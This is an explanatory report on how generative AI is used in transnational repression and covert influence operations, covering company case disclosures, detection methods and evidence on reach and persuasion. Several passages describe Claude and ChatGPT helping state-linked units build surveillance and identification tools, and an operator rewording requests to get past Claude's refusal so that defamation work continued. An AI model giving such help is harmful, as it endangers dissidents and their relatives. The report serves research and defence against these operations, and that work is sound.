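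This is the closest any published case comes to an AI model helping a state decide whom to coerce and how. It isn't clear whether Claude picked the ten people or the user supplied the names. The guidance might also have been a student's coursework, and Anthropic doesn't say whether the police acted on it. The case also falls outside transnational repression. *How Generative AI is Scaling Transnational Repression*, a commentary by three Citizen Lab researchers (Pundyk, Anstis and Michaelsen, 2026), treats it as domestic surveillance, according to the summary in *Generative AI in transnational repression cases and the response from AI companies* (2026).

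A separate operation, which Anthropic attributes with medium confidence to a contractor for the Chinese government, processed 15 to 30 or more foreign news articles a day. Claude scored each article for political sensitivity and wrote it up as a standard government briefing, sometimes with recommended actions for particular ministries. One person could read 30 articles a day, so Claude probably helped the contractor more by writing so many uniform briefings than by reading the news.

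The user who tried to recruit informants in Syria had a more aggressive plan for the *Uyghur Post*, an exile news outlet. The plan was to file mass complaints against the outlet's journalists, run a campaign with automated accounts, and claim that the journalists worked for foreign powers. Anthropic describes this only as a plan.

### The Iranian profiling units

Anthropic banned 16 accounts belonging to two Iranian units, which it linked with high confidence to paramilitary and domestic security bodies. Both units fed information into a shared system called "Arman". Its file on each person listed their national identity number, beliefs, criminal record and social media accounts, and had a tab labelled "action".

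One unit belonged to an organisation with seven departments and offices across Iran's provinces. It claimed to have profiled 6,388 Iranians in one year. That is about 17 a day, which an organisation of that size could manage without AI. The unit had Claude build a new interface for Arman and analyse 155,216 tweets, from which it identified 39 opposition and diaspora accounts.

The other unit, in the city of Qom, used Claude to write software. Its tools could match a phone number or messaging account to a real person. The unit also built a fake page that collected national identity numbers, a program that filed mass complaints on Telegram, and a Firefox extension. The extension looked like a tool for checking prayer times but harvested the identities of people on social networks.

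The tools that identify people are probably the most dangerous for critics. Someone in Berlin can criticise the Iranian government anonymously without putting relatives in Tehran at risk, but once officials know the critic's name and identity number, they can look for the family.

It is less clear how many critics abroad these units put at risk. Anthropic says most of the tools were part of surveillance inside Iran. The units also vetted candidates for official posts, so not every file concerned an opponent of the government. The 39 accounts are the clearest link to the diaspora. Anthropic doesn't say what, if anything, officials entered under "action" for the people behind them.

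Claude refused explicit requests for profiling and propaganda but helped with many of the tools, perhaps because the requests looked like ordinary programming.

### From a file to a threat

An 84-slide presentation from 2013 by a county public security bureau in Xinjiang, obtained by ICIJ, shows what officials can do with such files. It lists 18 methods for controlling "key individuals". One is to have relatives persuade the person to stop, which requires officers to know who the relatives are. Another, "cutting off oxygen", means reducing the person's income and controlling their bank accounts. Officers can also dig up "immoral behaviour" or make allies distrust each other, which requires some knowledge of people's private lives and friendships.

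Anthropic's users asked Claude for much the same information: scandals, personal networks and, in the Syrian case, relatives in Xinjiang. The overlap suggests what the files were for but doesn't prove that anyone used them. According to *Generative AI in transnational repression cases and the response from AI companies*, Pundyk and colleagues similarly note that Anthropic's report doesn't show that this research led to physical attacks.

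Police could build detailed files long before language models existed. When they arrested Jiang at 18, they already had a thick dossier on him that included private emails and comments by a primary school teacher. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, said in Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* that AI makes surveillance cheaper and more efficient but doesn't fundamentally change whom governments target.

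Faster research could still change who gets a file. A security service will reserve dossiers for prominent people if each one takes an analyst a week, but it can also write one on a college instructor if the work takes ten minutes. AI could plausibly widen repression in this way, but nobody has published figures comparing the targets before and after these offices began using it.

Police may not know who is behind an anonymous account, and AI could help them find out. AI does less to help deliver the threat, because someone still has to phone a critic's parents or knock on their door, and China has police in every town who can do that.

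### What happens to the targets

The International Consortium of Investigative Journalists and its partners interviewed 105 people in 23 countries whom Chinese authorities had targeted. Half said police or state security officers had questioned or intimidated their relatives back home. Sixty believed Chinese officials or their proxies had followed or spied on them, 27 described online smear campaigns, and 22 reported physical threats or assaults by civilian supporters of the Communist Party. China's embassy in Washington called allegations of transnational repression groundless.

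ICIJ's *Inside China Targets* explains that reporters checked these accounts against recordings of police interrogations, officers' messages and other documents. In one recording, an officer tells a parent that if their child in the United States keeps writing about politics, the child will be barred from China or, after returning, never allowed to leave. This is strong evidence that the threats happen, but it doesn't show how common they are, because ICIJ chose people who were already targets and were willing to talk.

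Officials can also carry out their threats. CIVICUS Lens' *Transnational repression* reports that the father of Anna Kwok, an exiled Hong Kong activist, received an eight-month sentence under national security laws.

Carmen Lau, a former Hong Kong district councillor who lives in Britain, learned in December 2024 that Hong Kong authorities had put a bounty of about $130,000 on her. Two days after she joined a protest in London, Hong Kong police took her aunt and uncle in for questioning. Five of her neighbours later received letters that included a recent photo of her and encouraged them to hand her over to the Chinese embassy. The Hong Kong government says it doesn't send anonymous letters.

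Lau has kept up her activism, but she wears a mask in public and no longer has any contact with her family in Hong Kong. She says a London counterterrorism officer advised her to avoid protests and limit what she does online. The officer presumably wanted to keep her safe, but following the advice would have given the Hong Kong authorities much of what they wanted.

Other critics do stop speaking out. Jiang told ICIJ that members of his group had quit after police pressured their families. An interview about the same investigation, CIVICUS Lens' *Democratic states have been slow to recognise Chinese transnational repression*, says many activists abroad have stopped their advocacy because they fear for relatives.

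The problem also affects critics of governments other than China's. Citizen Lab (2024) studied how states use gender and sexuality against women in exile, drawing on the experiences of 85 women from 24 countries. In interviews, the researchers behind the *Just Security* commentary found that digital threats cause fear and isolation and lead people to censor themselves or withdraw from advocacy. A submission to the United Nations, described by humanrightsdefenders.blog (2026), covered 66 cases of reprisals against people who had worked with the UN and noted growing self-censorship.

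Interviews can explain why someone stopped speaking, but they are a poor way to count such people, because the most afraid are the least likely to agree to one. A researcher quoted in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Democracies Are Scrambling to Respond as Transnational Repression Worsens* thinks ten cases go unreported for every one reported. This is an impression from talking to targets, so the real ratio could be quite different.

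Freedom House, an American organisation that tracks political rights, counts only direct, physical incidents in which governments try to silence critics abroad. Its report *Collaboration and Resistance* (Gorokhovskaia and Vaughan, 2026) recorded 126 incidents in 2025 and 1,375 since 2014, and found that at least 54 governments had made such attempts. Of the 2025 incidents, 97 were detentions or unlawful deportations, such as Thailand's deportation of 40 Uyghur men to China. These depend mainly on the host country's cooperation. The count leaves out online harassment and phone calls to critics' parents, so it would miss most of what AI might change.

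### Which harms involve AI

In the published cases, security agencies and their contractors use AI to write reports, sort people and build surveillance tools. The cases don't show that AI caused any particular threat. Tech Policy Press' *How AI is Powering Transnational Repression* calls AI systems a "core engine" of digital repression, which is a stronger claim than these cases support.

The evidence comes closest to linking AI to an actual effect in the case of restricted accounts. Hui's account was restricted, and the user with ties to Chinese law enforcement claimed that AI-made screenshots had accompanied some false complaints. But nobody has shown that such screenshots contributed to the restriction on Hui's account. Hui, Teacher Li and the pro-Taiwan user all still had active accounts at the end of November 2025.

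The user also reported that some dissidents had posted less or given up because of the harassment. OpenAI takes this claim seriously, and it fits what exiles say in interviews. But the reported methods included fake accounts, hostile posters and pressure on families, so even a dissident who gave up might not know which method had mattered most.

No published case links AI to a threat against a critic's relative. The people ICIJ interviewed described calls and visits from officers, methods the police had used for years. An AI model might have helped officers find the right family, but the targets would have no way of knowing.

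This secrecy also complicates the link between AI and self-censorship, because surveillance frightens people only if they know or suspect it is happening. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Silenced by Surveillance* describes how the daughter of Paul Rusesabagina, a Rwandan dissident, learned from a forensic examination that spyware had been on her phone. She was horrified that the operators could have known her private thoughts. An AI system that reads public posts leaves nothing on a phone for such an examination to find. Exiles may still censor themselves after reading that governments use these systems, so reports like Anthropic's could add to the fear while also helping people protect themselves.

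Anthropic and independent researchers could test whether AI-assisted surveillance leads to coercion by asking people named in the files whether, and when, police had approached them or their relatives. If approaches became more common soon after a file was written, and similar activists without files saw no such change, that would be the first good evidence of a link.

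## How operations are detected and disrupted

An investigator examining a suspicious account may want to know whether a machine made its content, whether the account is fake, and whether it secretly works with other accounts. Proof that a machine wrote a post is little help in answering the other two questions, though people often confuse the three.

Many honest people use ChatGPT to translate a post or correct their English. False accounts can operate without AI, as the Internet Research Agency's did. Accounts can also act together without deceiving anyone, as when trade union members all post the same slogan at noon.

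An AI-text detector would flag nearly every agent on a social platform built for AI agents, so it would not help identify any "puppets" that a single operator secretly controls. *Topological collapse of higher-order interactions bottlenecks collective intelligence in AI agent societies* (2026) describes a search for puppets on such a platform. The search flagged 115,232 of 174,458 agents for posting too much, posting in rapid bursts, repeating text or posting in step with others. A manual check of 200 flagged agents found that 94 per cent were puppets. But many of the flags came from posts less than a second apart, which are better evidence of automation than of a shared operator.

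Coordination doesn't prove that a state is involved. *Crude, Commercial, and Self-Referential* (2026) identified 734,173 coordinated Chinese-language accounts in the Japanese-language part of X. Most of the activity was commercial, and only 0.038 per cent of the posts made political claims.

### Text, faces and video

Detectors of AI text rely on language models' tendency to choose likely words. One tool, GLTR, runs a text through a language model and checks how often the next word was among the model's top guesses. People choose less likely words on average, but a single social media post has too few words for the average to be very reliable. *TRACE-Bot* (2026) therefore applies GLTR and a similar tool to all of an account's posts and pools the scores, though this can't help much with an account that posts only once.

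Researchers often grade a detector by its AUC, the probability that it rates a randomly chosen fake as more suspicious than a randomly chosen genuine item. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. In *TeleTwin*, Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026) had a language model imitate real Telegram channels that covered the conflicts in Gaza and Iran. A classifier that looked at short sequences of letters distinguished the imitations from the channels' real posts with an AUC of 0.96. But it also scored 0.66 when the imitations were replaced with real posts from a few months earlier, so it was partly picking up changes in subject. It had also learned from only that one model's imitations, and investigators usually don't know which model an operator uses.

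Early face generators put the eyes in almost the same place in every portrait, so investigators could identify a batch of fakes by overlaying the pictures. Newer generators don't have this flaw. Some add an invisible watermark to their pictures, but someone who runs an open-weight model can leave it out.

Comparing a picture with other evidence of the event can work better than studying the picture alone. Two Six Technologies' *More Sophistication, Less Slop* describes a plausible image of a wrecked civilian bus that a pro-Russian account used to blame Ukraine for an attack. Photos of the real bus showed much less damage. The comparison exposes the false claim even if nobody can prove which software made the image.

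### Signs of a false account

Detectors can also look at an account's history instead of its posts. Katyal (2026), in *Account-history features for social bot detection*, tested this on 2,432 Twitter accounts labelled by hand as bots or humans. One classifier used only account records, such as age, number of followers and how much of the profile the owner had filled in. It had an AUC of 0.977, against 0.830 for a classifier that used text features. Katyal then edited the bots' posts so that their numbers of links and hashtags looked more human. This made the text classifier perform worse but hardly affected the history classifier.

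These human and bot accounts were unusually easy to tell apart. About 46 per cent of the humans had a verified badge, compared with 1 per cent of the bots, so Katyal was partly comparing bots with celebrities and institutions. A real person who joined last month and has 12 followers would look much more like a bot. The data are also old, since Katyal measured the accounts' ages as of January 2018.

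Operators have adapted since then. Two Six Technologies, an American firm, found that pro-Russian and pro-Chinese fake accounts on X halved their output between 2024 and 2026. More of the pro-Russian accounts now stop posting for a long stretch each day, as a person would to sleep. Operators also reuse old accounts for new campaigns, which makes an account's creation date less useful for detection.

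The firm's own models had an average precision of 86 per cent (the share of flagged accounts that were fake) and a recall of 83 per cent (the share of fake accounts they found). The search excluded throwaway accounts that push a single story, so the figures don't cover campaigns like Doppelgänger's October wave.

One account's creation date proves nothing, but it would be odd for hundreds of supposed strangers who share the same posts to have joined within a few hours of each other. Web addresses can also reveal coordination. Alethea found that someone had registered the addresses of Doppelgänger's two fake French news sites seven seconds apart. The posts linked to 16 disposable addresses, all of which redirected through one server. A shared server is weaker evidence if it belongs to a large hosting company, because thousands of unrelated customers may use it.

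### Coordination networks

To find accounts that work together, researchers look for pairs that keep doing the same thing at nearly the same time. In the usual method, which *Detecting Coordinated Activities Through Temporal, Multiplex, and Collaborative Analysis* (2025) explains, they link two accounts that take the same action within a set time window and strengthen the link each time it happens again. The action can be posting identical text or, as *Israel-Hamas War on X* (2026) notes, promoting the same hashtags, accounts or web links.

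Suppose five invented accounts share links on the same day, and the time window is five minutes.

| Account | Election result | Article on a harbour | Article on a vaccine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 09:00 | 10:02 | 14:31 |
| Ben | 09:03 | 10:03 | 14:32 |
| Carla | 09:04 | 10:05 | 14:34 |
| Dev | 09:02 | 13:40 | 18:10 |
| Ella | 09:01 | – | – |

Each pair among Anna, Ben and Carla matches three times. Every other pair matches once, because all five shared the election result within five minutes. If one match were enough for a link, all five would look coordinated, although many other people may have shared the same news that morning.

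Researchers correct for this by giving rare items more weight. A common formula is ln(1 + N/n), where N is the number of accounts and n is the number that shared the item. Suppose there are 1,000 accounts, of which 500 shared the election result and four shared each article. The election result gets a weight of ln(3), or about 1.1, and each article gets ln(251), or about 5.5. The weights of shared items add up to about 12.1 for each pair among Anna, Ben and Carla, and 1.1 for every other pair. A cutoff of 5 would leave only Anna, Ben and Carla linked, but they could be either fake accounts or friends who read the same group chat.

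Very active accounts are another problem, because two people who each share hundreds of items will overlap a lot by chance. *A null model to detect coordinated online behavior* (Silva, Pote and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much overlap to expect. Its method randomly shuffles the data while keeping each account about as active and each item about as popular as before, then measures how similar the accounts are. In data from a Cuban operation, two pairs of accounts each had a similarity of about 0.74 out of 1. Chance produced a similarity that high less than 1 per cent of the time for the less active pair but more than 90 per cent of the time for the more active pair, so the more active pair's overlap was no reason for suspicion.

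Silva and colleagues tested the method on nine operations linked to six states. The best version had an average AUC of about 0.75, but the results varied widely. It separated the operations' accounts from genuine ones almost perfectly for Venezuela and Cuba, but scored 0.34 on one Iranian operation, which means it usually rated the genuine accounts as more suspicious. About half of the operations' accounts had shared too little for the method to score them. Platforms had already identified all nine operations, and others may be harder to find.

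### Tests on AI-run accounts

Detectors are hard to test on real campaigns because nobody has a complete list of the fake accounts. Antonakaki and Ioannidis avoided this problem by planting AI-written campaigns in real data from 195 Telegram channels. The campaigns spread invented claims through 5 to 20 fake channels.

Detectors that search for identical text easily found copy-and-paste campaigns, but did no better than guessing once a language model had reworded each post. Detectors based on shared links or posting times failed in the same way when the campaign lacked the pattern they relied on.

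A detector that compared the meaning of posts did much better. It used a model that turns each post into a list of numbers, with similar numbers for posts that have similar meanings, even in different languages. It found the planted channels almost perfectly when each one pushed the campaign's message four times a day. With one such post a day, its AUC was still 0.87 to 0.94, but the ten channels it ranked most suspicious included, on average, at most one planted channel.

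The false alarms were also spread unevenly. To catch 80 per cent of the channels in the hardest campaign, the detector had to flag about 17 per cent of the genuine ones. It flagged 30 per cent of "alternative geopolitics" channels and 27 per cent of those aligned with Iran, but none of the eight Israeli channels. Genuine channels that repeat the same sources look coordinated, so a platform that acted on these flags could unintentionally silence one political side more than another. *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* (2026) similarly warns that a detector trained on its own guesses may learn from its false alarms and suppress legitimate minority voices.

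When Antonakaki and Ioannidis put the campaigns into their simulation, where AI wrote the ordinary channels too, every detector failed. The simulated channels resembled each other about 40 times as much as the real ones did, so the planted ones no longer stood out. Detection could also become harder on real platforms if more people let AI write their posts. The simulation probably exaggerates the problem, though, because one model wrote everything.

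*Human, AI, and Hybrid Ensembles for Detection of Adaptive, RL-based Social Bots* (La Gatta, Subrahmanian and colleagues, 2026) examines bots that learn by trial and error to spread opinions without setting off a detector. It uses data from a five-day experiment on a mock social network with 225 recruited people and 80 bots. Existing detectors classified 39 to 56 per cent of accounts correctly, while the participants' pooled reports got 65 per cent right.

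One detector labelled every account a bot and was right 51 per cent of the time, so about half the accounts behind its score must have been bots, compared with 26 per cent in the whole experiment. Random guessing on such a mix would do about as well as the detectors. The human result overstates how well participants did, because it gives more weight to those who did well in the same experiment. Counting all reports equally gives 58 per cent. Participants never reported 38 of the 80 bots.

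The detectors improved a lot when La Gatta and colleagues retrained them on accounts from the experiment, but a platform can do this only after it has confirmed some of the bots. Published scores can also overstate how well detectors work. *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* reports that many tests compare bots with randomly chosen users, and recommends comparing them with genuine people who post just as often.

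### Why most alarms can be false

Even an excellent detector makes many mistakes when fake accounts are rare. Suppose 0.1 per cent of a platform's 100 million accounts are fake, and a test catches 99 per cent of the fakes but wrongly flags 1 per cent of the genuine accounts. It would catch 99,000 fakes and wrongly flag 999,000 genuine accounts.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
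| Fake | 99,000 | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| Genuine | 999,000 | 98,901,000 | 99,900,000 |

The test flags 1,098,000 accounts, of which only 99,000, or about 9 per cent, are fake. It therefore flags about ten genuine users for every fake account. This happens even though the test wrongly flags only 1 per cent of genuine accounts, because there are 999 genuine accounts for every fake one.

Real detectors would do worse. In its published test, Katyal's history classifier found 89 per cent of the bots, and 93 per cent of the accounts it flagged were bots. Judging by that figure, it wrongly flagged about 5 per cent of the humans. On the imaginary platform, fewer than 2 per cent of the accounts it flagged would be bots. The share was so much higher in the test mainly because 43 per cent of the accounts tested were bots.

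Running a second test on the flagged accounts helps if it makes different mistakes from the first. With the same error rates, such a test would leave about 98,000 fake and 10,000 genuine accounts flagged, so 91 per cent of the flags would be right. But if both tests are more likely to flag new accounts, the second will repeat many of the first one's errors.

Starting with a smaller group also helps. If half the accounts that spread a forged document are fake, 99 per cent of the test's flags in that group will be correct. Investigators therefore get more from a good lead, such as a leaked file or a tip from an AI company, than from scanning everybody. A platform can also match its response to the evidence. Confirming a phone number is a small nuisance for a genuine user who has been flagged, but a wrongly suspended user may lose years of posts and contacts.

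### What AI companies detect and pass on

AI companies look for patterns in how people use their models. The operator behind the invented news in Bangladesh used 29 Claude accounts in turn, partly to avoid detection. But the operator's script kept sending the same request, so changing accounts didn't hide the pattern. After banning the accounts, Anthropic built detection methods based on the operation's behaviour because it expected the operator to try again.

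A small use of AI can also expose an operation that mostly works without it. OpenAI investigated AI-generated social media posts, which led it to the International Burke Institute and its mostly copied articles. If the operators had written their own promotional posts, the company might never have looked at the institute.

When a company finds an operation, it usually passes on a list of indicators, such as web domains, account names and internet addresses. The recipient searches its own records for them and may find other accounts that the same people run. Companies followed the Iranian operation STORM-2035 from one service to the next in this way. In the French advertising agency case, Anthropic published a sample of the fake news sites and made the full list available separately. The company also shares indicators with other companies, researchers and, in some cases, authorities.

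An independent finding adds more evidence than one that repeats an earlier finding. X appears to have decided, without relying on OpenAI's assessment, to suspend the accounts that falsely claimed a leak of ChatGPT data. This decision supports the view that the accounts were fake, though X may have removed them for ordinary spam. The suspensions would add little evidence if X had only acted on a tip from OpenAI.

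### Uneven refusals

AI models can also refuse to help, but they often refuse one part of an operation and assist with another. ChatGPT refused to write personal attacks on the dissident Teacher Li but wrote posts about data centres for the same users. In the "Tech and Tariffs" case, a user wanted a system to monitor "key persons" on social media. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT gave about 500 words of general advice on storing and managing the data but no ideas for collecting it.

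Rewording can also get around a refusal. The Turkish company that targeted Malaysian voters had Claude work on a file of false allegations. Claude identified one document as political defamation and refused. The operator then negotiated milder wording, and Anthropic found that the work continued toward the same goal.

Models are inconsistent partly because many requests look innocent on their own, as in the Syrian recruitment case. A model that refused them all would fail many honest users. Company investigators can review an account's whole history, so they are better placed to spot a plan spread over weeks, but usually only after the model has already helped.

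Refusals can still delay an operator, and a string of them may draw attention to the account. But they can't stop someone who has another model, as the campaign against Sanae Takaichi showed. The published cases don't show how often models refuse.

### The NATO StratCom experiment

The NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence, a research centre in Riga, tests social media platforms by buying fake engagement and tracking what happens to it. *Social Media Manipulation for Sale* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts, 2026) reports on the latest round, which ran from September to November 2025. The researchers opened 28 accounts on seven platforms, published 126 non-political posts and paid ten sellers for likes, comments, views, shares and followers. They received more than 100,000 of these from about 30,000 fake accounts. A fake account on Instagram or X cost about one euro cent.

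The team checked how much of the engagement was left after four weeks and how many of the accounts had gone after five.

| Platform | Fake accounts removed | Fake engagement still online |
|---|---|---|
| VKontakte | 96% | 70% |
| X | 82% | 43% |
| YouTube | 55% | 56% |
| Bluesky | 55% | 100% |
| Facebook | 39% | 79% |
| Instagram | 22% | 84% |
| TikTok | 4% | 68% or 83% |

Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues give two different figures for TikTok's remaining engagement. On average the platforms removed 50 per cent of the accounts in 2025, up from 13 per cent in 2024. Without VKontakte, a Russian network, the 2025 average would be about 43 per cent.

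Removing an account doesn't always undo what it did. Bluesky deleted more than half of the fake accounts but none of the engagement they had produced, so readers would still have seen inflated like counts.

User reports led to few removals. Five days after the team reported a sample of the fake accounts, no platform had removed more than a quarter of them, and X had removed only 2.5 per cent. The accounts still online after five weeks were probably the harder ones to detect, especially on X, so X may act on a larger share of reports about other fake accounts.

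TikTok was the only platform that agreed to discuss the results. It removed the fake activity from the posts the team showed it, but left similar activity on the others. It seems to have used the tip only to delete the activity reported, when it could also have used it to find more.

The experiment also used GPT-4o to write posts, other tools to make pictures and short videos, and a commercial service to publish them on all seven platforms without further human help. Opening accounts automatically was harder. It worked on TikTok, Instagram, X and YouTube, but Facebook and Bluesky suspended the accounts at once.

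These results are good evidence about cheap bots that boost harmless posts. They are weaker evidence about carefully built personas, which may survive longer because they have a history and real friends. But the two kinds of activity overlap. Some of the bots also promoted content praising China's military, although the experiment can't show who paid for that.

### Bans, sanctions and seized domains

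Banned operators often come back. OpenAI exposed the Russian operation "Stop News" in October 2024, and by the following year the group was using ChatGPT again to write for the same fake news outlets. It used far fewer AI-generated images than before and more short videos. According to OpenAI, the group had ChatGPT write instructions that seemed intended for other companies' video generators. The new videos reached few people, but the operation had never had much of an audience, so the ban may not be the reason.

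A ban by one AI company matters less if the operator has accounts with several. In October 2025 OpenAI wrote that it was increasingly finding operators who appeared to use more than one model. A banned operator still loses saved conversations and working routines, and the ban gives investigators a record that helps them recognise the operator later. Nobody has published figures on how long banned operators usually take to return.

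Doppelgänger has survived suspensions, sanctions and domain seizures. The US Justice Department seized some of its web domains in 2024, but Alethea found it using new copies of news sites it had imitated before, at addresses with different endings. New addresses are cheap, but a seizure still breaks the links that people have already shared, and the court papers can give the public evidence that would otherwise stay secret.

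Sanctions can make it harder for a firm to use Western banks and suppliers, and may discourage people from working for it, but they do little to stop a Moscow agency whose main client is the Russian state. X's suspensions worked faster against the October wave, since most of the posts had disappeared by the day after it ended. The operators could open more accounts, so X will have to keep suspending them.

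The NATO experiment offers some evidence that enforcement makes operations more expensive by raising the price of fake engagement. X removed the largest share of fake engagement and became the most expensive platform on which to buy it. But prices on Facebook fell even though it removed more than the year before, so other things clearly affect the price too.

Bans by AI companies also don't stop CopyCop and China's "cyber special operations" from using open-weight models, which they run themselves. Investigators of these operations have to rely on what remains visible, such as accounts, web domains and payments.

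Payments are hard to trace, but they may be a better target than the accounts. Latvia's Financial Intelligence Unit examined the NATO team's ten cryptocurrency payments and could reliably trace only four, because the others went through services that pool their customers' money. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues report that one seller, probably based in Russia, had received about $265,000 since September 2023. EU sanctions forbid crypto companies to provide wallets to people in Russia. If EU law applies to the exchange that holds this seller's wallet, closing the wallet could hurt the business more than deleting another thousand accounts, which cost a cent each.

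## Whether covert campaigns reach people and change their minds

A covert influence operation can succeed or fail at four levels. Output is the amount of material the operators publish. Reach is the number of real people who see it. Persuasion is a change in what those people believe or plan to do. A political result is a change such as a different election winner or a new law. Sponsors mostly pay for persuasion and political results, but these are much harder to measure than output and reach.

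### Why success at one level doesn't carry over to the next

Publishing a lot of material doesn't guarantee that people will see it. The French advertising agency LKM published almost 9,000 articles that hardly anyone reacted to.

OpenAI found a case in which similar AI-written tweets reached audiences of very different sizes. A user connected to Rybar, a pro-Russian media brand whose main Telegram channel has about 1.4 million subscribers, asked ChatGPT for seven tweets in one prompt. Six appeared on X, each from a different account. The most popular got over 150,000 views, on an account with more than 600,000 followers. The least popular got 57 views, on an account with 827 followers. OpenAI concluded that follower counts probably mattered more than the use of AI. ChatGPT wrote all six tweets, so its use doesn't explain the difference in views. But six tweets are a small sample, and the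 large account also got more views per follower, so follower counts don't explain everything.

Reach doesn't guarantee persuasion either. *Cheap Tricks* (Sadek and Fulde-Hardy, 2025) reports that Shadow Play, a group of at least 30 pro-China YouTube channels, had 120 million views and 730,000 subscribers but failed to attract likes, shares and comments from real people. Some viewers may have left after a few seconds, and others probably already agreed with the videos.

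Low engagement is only a rough sign of failure, though. People can believe a video without clicking anything, or share it to make fun of it. Sadek and Fulde-Hardy report that posts by CopyCop, the Russian network of fake news sites, got minimal engagement, while the French agency VIGINUM thought the operation had achieved very high visibility. Both can be true, because people can see a post without engaging with it.

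Someone who is persuaded may still not affect politics. They may live abroad, choose not to vote, or care more about another issue. Rival campaigns may also win them back.

An operation can also reach politicians without first persuading the public. The Russian operators behind "Dark Clark" got a response from a member of the European Parliament, though they hadn't persuaded any large part of the Polish public. A forged document that fools one minister could change a policy even if nobody else reads it.

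### The published ratings

OpenAI and Anthropic rate most of the influence operations they expose on the Breakout Scale, which measures how far material has spread. For "Stop News", the table shows the rating that OpenAI (2025) gave after reviewing its earlier assessment. All the other ratings date from 2026, and the one for "Tech and Tariffs" comes from OpenAI's *“Tech and Tariffs” Campaign* (2026).

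| Operation | Source | Category | Main reason for the rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Dark Clark" (Russia) | OpenAI, reported by Bot Mutiny | Five | A politician responded in public |
| Central African Republic (Russia) | Anthropic | Four | Daily radio broadcasts and local news coverage |
| "Trolling Stone" (several countries) | OpenAI | Four, low end | Articles on Argentine news sites |
| "No Bell" (probably Russia) | OpenAI | Four, low end | Articles on African news sites |
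| "Fish Food" (Rybar, probably Russia) | OpenAI | Three, top end | Wide spread across social media |
| International Burke Institute (Russia) | OpenAI | Three, lower end | Several platforms and some signs of real readers |
| Three Iranian propaganda bodies | Anthropic | Three | Sympathetic channels on several platforms |
| Campaign against the Muslim Brotherhood (UAE) | Anthropic | Three | Activity on several platforms |
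| Invented news in Bangladesh | Anthropic | Three | Matching videos on several platforms |
| LKM (France, client unknown) | Anthropic | Two | Spread only through its own sites and accounts |
| BBS (Turkey, client unknown) | Anthropic | Two | Several platforms but no breakout |
| Mojahedin network (exile group) | Anthropic | Two | Spread through its own media and accounts |
| "Stop News" (Russia) | OpenAI | Two | Apparent partnerships with British sites were probably fictional |
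| Political posts in Kenya | Anthropic | One | Stayed within its own network on one platform |
| "Tech and Tariffs" (China) | OpenAI | One | One platform and no breakout |

The companies didn't rate some operations, including China's "cyber special operations" and the Russian state media staff's use of Claude. OpenAI's overview reports no meaningful breakout for "Data Center Bandwagon", the other Chinese campaign that OpenAI exposed in June 2026. SlashGear's *OpenAI Claims Fake Social Media Accounts Make Americans Hate Data Centers* reports a Category One rating for "the campaign", but OpenAI described two, so it isn't clear which one received the rating.

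Four of the 15 operations reached Category Four or higher. None of the five operations in OpenAI's first report, published in May 2024, scored above Category Two, according to Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops* (2024). The higher scores suggest that operators have made progress, though the increase may come partly from which cases the companies choose to publish.

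The four highest-rated operations all earned their ratings with help from news outlets or a radio station. Their own accounts did much worse. "Trolling Stone" defended Konstantin Rudnev, an alleged Russian cult leader arrested in Argentina, and its typical Facebook post got fewer than ten reactions. "No Bell" published articles under the name Manuel Godsin, the invented academic whose work also appeared in Nigeria, but its largest reported Facebook page had only about 3,000 followers.

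### What the scale misses

The Breakout Scale records the furthest point that material reached, which can be a poor guide to how many people saw it. "Trolling Stone" outranks "Fish Food" because a few Argentine news sites carried its articles, but one "Fish Food" tweet got over 150,000 views, probably more than many of those articles. A regional paper may still be more useful to the operators than a large Telegram channel, because the paper's readers are less likely to agree with Russia already.

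The scale also works badly for small but important audiences. The operator whom Anthropic linked to UAE officials wrote testimony for the UN Human Rights Council, which has 47 member states. Anthropic gave the operation a Three for its social media activity and wrote that a higher rating would require evidence of broad public attention or policy impact. If the testimony had changed one delegation's vote, the operator might have considered the campaign a success, but the rating would have stayed the same unless somebody noticed the connection. For similar reasons, the scale is of little use for assessing attempts to recruit an official or frighten a dissident, where the intended audience may be one person.

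Slow effects are another gap in the evidence. Psychologists have found since the 1970s that people tend to rate a statement as more believable when they have seen it before. A campaign that repeats a claim for years might therefore work even if no single post has a visible effect. OpenAI made a related argument about the Burke Institute, which it considered important less for its current audience than because it looked credible and its operators could expand it later. Such arguments may be right, but they could be used to defend any failed campaign. Showing a slow effect would require surveying the same people over several years and comparing those who saw more of the material with those who saw less.

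Some ratings are low because the operations were stopped early. Anthropic writes that it disrupted several, including LKM's, before they could build an audience. A Category Two rating for such a network describes what it had achieved when Anthropic banned it. With another year, the network might have achieved more, or it might have kept publishing articles that nobody read, as many others have.

Undiscovered operations have no rating, which could bias the record in either direction. Investigators may find successful campaigns more easily, because a larger audience includes more people who might notice something odd. But a campaign that hides its sponsor well may reach a large audience because nobody suspects it.

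### Tests of AI-written propaganda

Experiments can measure persuasion more directly than ratings can, because researchers decide who sees the material. In *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (2024), Goldstein, Chao and colleagues ran an early test with GPT-3, a language model from 2020. They took six articles from covert campaigns linked to Russia and Iran, had GPT-3 write new articles that made the same claims, and surveyed 8,221 Americans. Among people who had not read an article on the subject, 24.4 per cent agreed with the propaganda's main claim, compared with 47.4 per cent of those who read the original article and 43.5 per cent of those who read GPT-3's version. A person could close the gap between the two versions by improving GPT-3's instructions or discarding its weakest articles.

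An increase of 19 percentage points is very large for political persuasion. One reason is that the claims were fairly obscure. Few Americans can have had a firm opinion, for example, on the claim that Saudi Arabia would help pay for a wall on the US border with Mexico. Another reason is that participants answered right after reading. The experiment is good evidence that a machine could match human propagandists even then, but it doesn't show that either would persuade many people who already had strong views.

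Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025), in *Generative propaganda*, studied DCWeekly, a site that posed as an American news outlet and belonged to the Russian network around John Mark Dougan. At first it mostly copied articles from other sites with light changes. In September 2023 it started using OpenAI's technology to rewrite them. Its daily output more than doubled, and it covered a wider range of subjects. Wack and colleagues showed articles from before and after the change to 880 American adults, who found the newer ones about as persuasive and credible as the older ones.

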